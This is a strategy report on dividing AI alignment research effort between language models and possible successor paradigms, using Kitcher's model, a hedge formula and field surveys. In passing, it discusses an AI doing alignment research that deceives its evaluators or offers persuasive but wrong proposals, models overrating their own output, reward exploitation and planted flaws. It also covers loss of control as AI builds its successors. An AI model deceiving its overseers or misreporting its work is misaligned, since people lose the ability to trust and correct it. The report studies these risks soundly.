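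Small faults could also accumulate. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic warns that if AI came to build its own successors, occasional misalignment could become more common and harder to understand until people lost control. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals, for example, the chance of all ten generations doing so would be about 60%. Supporters of bootstrapping are counting on each generation to be better than the last at catching mistakes, so that the chance of passing on the intended goals rises over time.

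### Convincing but wrong

Byrnes makes two objections to having AI do alignment research. The first is that an unaligned AI wouldn't care about solving the problem. At best it would want to impress the people judging its work, and he says there is abundant evidence that "people can be impressed by incorrect alignment ideas". At worst it would try to deceive them.

This problem can arise even if the model isn't scheming. If developers trained a model on how highly people rate its research proposals, training would reward persuasive proposals whether or not they were correct, and the model might sincerely believe even the mistaken ones. Researchers could catch some mistakes by experiment, but a flaw in a proposal for controlling a superintelligence might not show up until the proposal was tried on one.

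His second objection is to relying on the successor itself for help. He expects that by the time a brain-like AGI could contribute to alignment research, it could very easily invent superintelligence, which would take only a little more trial and error. Alignment would still require new concepts and an ability to anticipate unfamiliar problems. This objection doesn't apply to language models, which could start alignment research earlier, though he doubts they will ever be autonomous researchers.

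Even if AI could do alignment research by then, faster research would not necessarily give people more time. Suppose aligning a successor takes 100 person-years of work and making it superintelligent takes 30. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times as productive, alignment still takes more than three times as much work, and the dangerous system arrives sooner. AI assistance helps most if it speeds up alignment more than the rest of AI research, or if developers choose to direct more of it to alignment.

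### How much research AI does now

Language models now do more research than Byrnes's comparison with programming tools suggests. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share of research that AI performs alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents. Leading research under supervision requires much less independent judgment than deciding alone which safety problems matter.

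METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, has partly checked how much difference this makes by studying Anthropic for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

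A small experiment offers similar evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

Both findings mainly concern work with a clear score. Capabilities research has plenty of such work, such as making a program run faster. Some alignment research does too. For example, researchers can test an auditing tool on a model in which they have planted a flaw. But nobody has a way to score whether a reward function would make a superintelligence honest. On this evidence, AI may currently be speeding up capabilities research more than the hardest parts of alignment.

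Speeding up researchers' work also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments still take time and computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. If the same were true of alignment research, working five times as fast would fit four years of progress into a two-year warning, which is still less than RLHF took. The guess is very uncertain, and theoretical work might speed up more because it needs fewer experiments.

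### How good AI is at research

Safety researchers would have to repeat many old experiments on a successor to today's AI, and AI is already well suited to that job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes rapid progress on a related benchmark, CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Adapting an experiment to an unfamiliar kind of AI would be harder, because the old code might not run and the old measurements might not mean the same thing.

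AI's judgement about what to try next is also improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But a good next step is easier to recognise than a good research programme, because researchers can often see within hours or days whether the step helped.

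There is less evidence about alignment research itself. Winsome Marketing, a firm that summarised Anthropic's findings, says Claude completed an open-ended AI safety project in April 2026, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without step-by-step instructions. This shows that a model can carry out such a project, but not that it can tell when its conclusions are wrong.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models tested on Epoch AI's own office work fell short of its standard for employees. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious fault for bootstrapping, in which an AI may have to judge another AI's alignment research or its own. It also makes Byrnes's worry more concrete, because a model that overrates its own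 work could pass on a flawed idea without intending to deceive.

These weaknesses may not last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in the first round of tests in October. In November Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. A model's benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much research people could hand over to it.

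If language models keep improving, indirect transfer will be worth more the later a successor arrives. If one arrived in 2027, the AI available then could run many experiments but would still misjudge its own work. By the 2030s, the early part of Byrnes's range, language models might be much better at alignment research, unless they have reached the ceiling he expects.

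## How to divide research effort between paradigms

Researchers may not have time to align a successor paradigm once it appears, even with AI's help, so some people want the field to spread its effort across several paradigms now. They often borrow an idea from investing, where someone who can't tell which company will do well buys shares in several.

### The portfolio argument

The training programme MATS has described the work it supports as a "diverse portfolio" that might be useful in different scenarios. That work has included tests for deception in language models and Wentworth's search for theorems about agents of any kind.

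AE Studio, a software consultancy that puts its profits into research, makes the case with a calculation. If 100 unexplored ideas about alignment each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the probability that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 ideas, it is over 99%.

This is a good reason to think the field is missing something, but finding it is harder. If 600 researchers split evenly across the 100 ideas, each idea would get six people, and on average only one of the 100 would turn out to be crucial. Each idea's chance of being crucial may also not be independent of the others. If most of the ideas assume that AI will be a neural network trained on human text, they could all fail together.

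Neglected approaches to alignment are also different from neglected kinds of AI, so a portfolio of unusual ideas can still give little protection against a change of paradigm. For example, one of AE Studio's main projects is to work out how the brain produces empathy and other social traits, and to build something similar into AI. This sounds like Byrnes's programme, and Byrnes commented on a draft of the plan. But AE Studio thinks AGI is unlikely to mimic the brain, and has been trying its ideas on language models as well as RL agents.

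A larger supply of money strengthens the portfolio argument. Donors with little to give worry mainly about backing bad projects, but donors with plenty may do more harm by missing whole categories of good ones. Research on an unfamiliar kind of AI is easy to miss because applicants can rarely promise a measurable result. Some people who favour uncorrelated bets suggest giving small grants to very different projects, reviewing them after six to twelve months and expanding the ones that do unexpectedly well. That should work for experiments, but it is less suited to theories about a successor to current AI, because they may look equally good or bad until someone builds it.

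### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asks what would happen if all scientists worked on whichever theory the evidence favoured. In the 1780s, chemists disagreed about whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51% to 49% one morning, and that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures at noon. Perfectly rational chemists would all have changed sides when they heard the result, and until then none of them would have been working on the theory that turned out to be right.

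Kitcher concludes that a community can benefit from people who stick with a theory longer than the evidence justifies. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit went on developing the theory of continental drift. The fact that nobody else is working on a theory can be a good reason to work on it, even for a scientist who doesn't believe it.

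His model concerns chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods to choose from. If n of them use method i, its chance of success is

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly it responds to more people. Each additional chemist adds less than the one before. If there are N chemists and at most one of the methods can succeed, the best number to put on method 1 is

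n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.2 and k = 0.05, the best division is 61 on method 1 and 39 on method 2, even though everyone agrees that method 1 is three times as promising. This division gives a 74% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 100 use method 1. But if k is only 0.01, all 100 should use method 1, because adding chemists to it would still raise its chance of success considerably.

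Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of researchers, where the first few achieve very little. A researcher who switches to such a method alone is probably wasting their time, and it takes the head of a laboratory to move a whole team at once.

Ambition can partly replace a planner in spreading researchers across methods. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. As Method 1 becomes crowded, some chemists do better by switching. In the example, they stop switching when the split is 85 to 15, which gives a 70% chance of success. Alignment researchers have a weaker incentive to spread out, because someone who works out how to align a brain-like AGI may get no credit for decades, or ever, while a good paper on language models can lead to a job this year.

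Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised Kitcher's model and developed another, which *Division of Cognitive Labor* outlines. They treat research approaches as points on a landscape, where a point's height represents how much scientists would gain by working there. The scientists don't know the landscape in advance and have to explore it. Kitcher's chemists know each method's chance of success, which he admitted was an idealisation. Alignment research is more like exploration, which is another reason to send a few people into an empty area early to find out whether it deserves more. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of these models, attributes many of the benefits of dividing labour to differences between researchers, but also discusses the burdens of diversity. One burden for grant-makers is that few people are qualified to judge an unusual proposal.

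Kitcher's chemists need only one method to work, and their own choices help determine which one does. Alignment researchers, by contrast, have little say over which kind of AI becomes dangerous first and need to be ready for whichever it is, so their problem is closer to deciding how much insurance to buy.

### A formula for the size of the hedge

The following model is original to this report and only illustrative. Let p be the probability that the current paradigm leads to dangerous AI, and assume that otherwise a successor does. Let x be the share of today's effort that goes to the current paradigm, and t the share of that work that transfers to the successor. Let w be the effort that people or AI systems could add after the first warning, as a share of today's total.

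If the current paradigm leads to dangerous AI, the useful effort is x. If a successor does, the useful effort is 1 − x spent on it directly, plus tx that transfers, plus w. Effort has diminishing returns, which the model represents by taking logarithms, so that going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The best division maximises

p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(1 − x + tx + w)

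At the maximum, moving a little effort either way makes no difference:

p / x = (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − x + tx + w)

Solving for x gives

x = p(1 + w) / (1 − t)

or 1 if that is smaller. The hedge is whatever remains, 1 − x.

| p | t | w | Current paradigm | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% | None |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
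| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 33% | 67% |

When nobody can add effort later, the best hedge is zero once t, the share of language-model work that would transfer to a successor, reaches 1 − p, the chance of a successor. For someone who puts that chance at 20%, the best hedge is zero if at least 20% of the work would transfer. Small disagreements about how much would transfer can matter as much as large ones about the future of AI.

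Most of the disagreement between the camps comes from these three inputs. The views of DeepMind's safety researchers imply a high p, a fairly high t and a high w, the last because they plan to have AI do much of the later work. Higher values of all three make the hedge smaller. Byrnes's views imply low values for all three. He hasn't put numbers on p and t, but if both were 0.1 and w were zero, the hedge would be 89%. Greenblatt and Wentworth differ mainly over t and w.

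The formula can also test the position of someone who thinks another route to powerful AI is as likely as not, but who works almost entirely on language models. With p = 0.5, putting only 5% of effort into the hedge would be right if 47% of the work on language models transferred to the other route. It would also be right if 10% transferred and the field could add 71% of its present effort after the warning. Neither assumption is impossible, but anyone who gives even odds and works only on language models is relying on one like them.

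The model leaves out a good deal, including tractability. If work on language models were ten times as productive, its value would become ln(10x), which equals ln 10 + ln x, and the best x would stay the same. Productivity did affect the earlier threshold, p > 1/(1 + k), because that calculation ignored diminishing returns. The truth is probably between the two, since returns diminish, but perhaps more slowly than in the logarithmic model.

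The logarithm also exaggerates the danger of having no preparation. It makes an empty field, where t and w are both zero, infinitely bad, so the calculation always favors some hedge.

The model includes only one successor, but there are several candidates. With t and w at zero, the total hedge stays the same and the field should divide it in proportion to each candidate's probability. If p were 0.8, four equally likely candidates would get 5% each. Work that applies to several candidates is therefore worth more than the formula suggests.

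Hedging work can also transfer to the current paradigm. For example, research on how to reward honesty might help with language models trained by reinforcement learning. If a fifth of the hedging work also counted towards the current paradigm, the hedge in the table would rise from 11% to 16%.

### How the field divides its people and money

Byrnes guessed in *Foom & Doom 1* that over 95% of the field expects language models to lead to superintelligence, including nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the main policy institutes. Two surveys from 2025 suggest that he is about right, at least for technical research.

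*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and that another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. It puts each organisation in a single category. It lists eight people in active agent foundations groups and four in the Alignment Research Center's theory group, and counts Byrnes and ARIA as one each, for a total of 14, or 2% of the technical workforce. Adding the three university groups listed under reinforcement learning safety brings the total to 43, or 7%.

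These figures are rough estimates based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. ARIA's single entry leaves out the researchers it pays elsewhere, and a large "miscellaneous" category may contain other hedges. One commenter said that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 in the survey. Another estimated from past revisions that the whole count might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If most of the missing people are at leading laboratories, the true share of hedging is smaller.

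Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research topic instead. These are some of its estimates:

| Topic | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Improving current models by adjusting their outputs | Over 500 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 20–70 |
| AE Studio's neglected approaches | 15 |
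| "Scientist AI", which would model the world without pursuing goals | 1–10 |
| Wentworth's natural abstractions and related work | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 |

The first row is nearly as large as the other survey's total because it includes the teams that tune commercial models. The topics overlap, and Arb Research spent only about two hours on each, so adding up the rows would be misleading. But at least a hundred times as many people work on improving current models as on brain-like AGI.

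If the hedge is 5%, t is 0.1 and w is zero, the formula implies the field is acting as though p were about 0.86. That belief is defensible, but p could also be lower and the field could be counting on its own growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts growth in technical staff at 21% a year, so the field would have 46% more people after two years. If all the newcomers worked on the successor, w would be 0.46, and with p = 0.5 and t = 0.1 the best hedge would fall from 44% to 19%. But newcomers take time to become useful, and language models would still need attention.

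Funding is harder to divide by paradigm. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers donors one by one, but many of its figures are best guesses, and some grants may appear twice because one funder passes money to another. Arb Research lists most of the AI industry as funding work on improving current models, and only the Astera Institute as funding brain-like AGI safety. ARIA's £59 million programme is the main evidence of larger funding for less conventional work, though it has since moved towards securing software.

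A small research group can grow quickly. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) reports that Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training, began in 2023 with $143,000 from four people who give away money on donors' behalf. It later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant that the foundation Coefficient Giving has made. Manifund was raising money for more such grants and chose its successes as examples, so this case is little evidence of how often small grants succeed. Timaeus also mainly works on understanding neural networks rather than preparing for their replacement.

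### Who should do the work

The best split of effort for the field differs from the best split for each researcher, because researchers have different skills. Suppose an interpretability researcher could do ten units of useful work on language models or two on the brain's social drives, while a neuroscientist could do three on language models or six on social drives. Moving the interpretability researcher from language models to social drives would lose ten units and gain two, while moving the neuroscientist would lose three and gain six.

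Comparative advantage is therefore an objection to moving people at random, but not to hedging. It suggests hedging by recruiting neuroscientists, mathematicians and reinforcement learning researchers who would not otherwise work on language models. AE Studio started out working on brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a machine, and chose its alignment projects partly to use that experience. It suspects that alignment researchers' strength in mathematics and computer science has limited their exposure to recent cognitive science.

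A more serious objection is that early work on a successor may be poor. Researchers can't test it on the real system, and a wrong assumption can make years of it useless. New alignment researchers tend to struggle even with systems that exist. AE Studio expects its own engineers to struggle too, and proposes pairing them with a few experienced researchers who have more ideas than time.

This objection lowers the value of the first few years of work more than the value of having started, because researchers spend some of that time learning what the problem is, which they would otherwise have to do during a short warning period. It is also a reason against hiring a hundred people to study one detailed guess about the successor paradigm. But if such work needs a critical mass of researchers, spreading those people over a hundred guesses would be no better.

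### The danger of helping to build the successor

Research meant to make a successor safe could also make it arrive sooner. Someone who works out how the cortex learns, in order to control an AI that learns the same way, will have found what others need to build one. The formula leaves out this risk, so using it means assuming that a hedge can do no harm.

Byrnes wants more preparation for a new paradigm than almost anyone, but he is also among the most worried that research could help invent one. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that inventing the next paradigm is "not part of the solution, but rather part of the problem". He thinks the main obstacle to AGI is a shortage of ideas, and that the people most likely to supply them are researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Almost all the ones he can think of describe their work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability",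 "robustness" or even "interpretability", and he thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. They can also present themselves as allies of campaigners against language models, which they dislike too. He sees little hope of regulating this work because it needs so little equipment.

A simple rule such as "fund alternatives to language models" is dangerous because a proposal to build a more controllable kind of AI can look like an ideal hedge while doing more for capabilities than for safety. Arb Research describes AE Studio's programme as a search for "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that improve both safety and capability. Developers have good reason to adopt such methods, which is an advantage, but they could also speed up the development of a successor to language models.

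There is a reasonable case for building some alternatives. AE Studio wants more work on designs that researchers could prove safe, and argues that these designs need extra attention because they aren't yet competitive. If one caught up, developers might choose it over something worse, and safety researchers would have helped decide what succeeded the current paradigm. But the design would have to stay safe once developers tried to make it as capable as possible, and the research would have to avoid producing a faster route to an unsafe system.

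A funder can reduce the risk by asking how useful the results would be to someone who didn't care about safety. Tests, monitors and secure test environments wouldn't help such a person much. Research on which drives to give an agent might help a little more, and a better learning algorithm would help the most. By this standard, Byrnes's work on social drives is much less dangerous than working out how the cortex learns. AE Studio says an alignment plan isn't viable if it can't avoid its own risks. It gives the example of brain-computer interfaces, which could make malicious people more capable and reveal information that an AI could use to manipulate people.

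### Cheap ways to hedge

Repeating important safety experiments on systems that aren't transformers is probably the hedge that takes the least effort, because the systems already exist. Paulo and colleagues did this with recurrent language models in 2024, and Arb Research lists several later studies of the same kind. *Interpreting learned search*, by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, examines a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and identifies the parts that predict the result of a move and estimate how good a position is. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied how planning arises in reinforcement learning agents, and another group extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people could learn.

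Unlike Paulo's experiments, these studies cover agents that don't learn from human text. Researchers could repeat them routinely whenever a new design reached a modest level of ability, checking whether probes still worked on it, whether it exploited flawed rewards and whether auditors could find a flaw planted in it. Diffusion language models would be a good place to start, since ByteDance already does research on them that Arb Research calls impressive. AI coding agents could adapt much of the software. The results would replace guesses about t with measurements.

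Another hedge is to keep small groups of experts on the main candidates. Brain-like AGI safety has so few people that losing one could end most of the work. Adding ten would take less than 2% of technical safety researchers and might at least triple the number working on brain-like AGI. Arb Research describes another group, of at most ten people, who expect later AI to run on different hardware, such as chips modelled on neurons, and are looking for ways to describe an AI's goals that don't depend on the hardware. Most groups like these will probably study something that never matters. But a few hundred people were enough to keep neural network research going in the 1970s, and safety researchers need only enough expertise to teach others quickly if a paradigm returns.

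Funders and laboratories could also agree in advance what evidence would make them move people. Such evidence might include:

- A new learning method matches a language model on a wide range of tasks with a tenth of the computing power, and other researchers reproduce the result.
- A leading developer moves a large part of its training budget to a different method.
- Several standard safety tests stop working on a new design.
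- A system that never trained on human text does paid intellectual work that language models can't.

Byrnes thinks the last of these signs would come too late, because superintelligence might follow within weeks. The earlier signs are less reliable, since most methods that look promising end up failing. False alarms are tolerable if the first response is small, such as asking 20 people to spend three months repeating the main experiments.

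An agreement made in advance would also help avoid the problem in Kitcher's story, where everyone works on one theory until noon and then switches to the other together. With t = 0.1 and w = 0, the formula raises the hedge by about 11 percentage points each time p falls by 0.1. If new evidence lowered p from 0.8 to 0.7, the hedge would go from 11% to 22%. Even at p = 0.6, two-thirds of the field would stay on language models.
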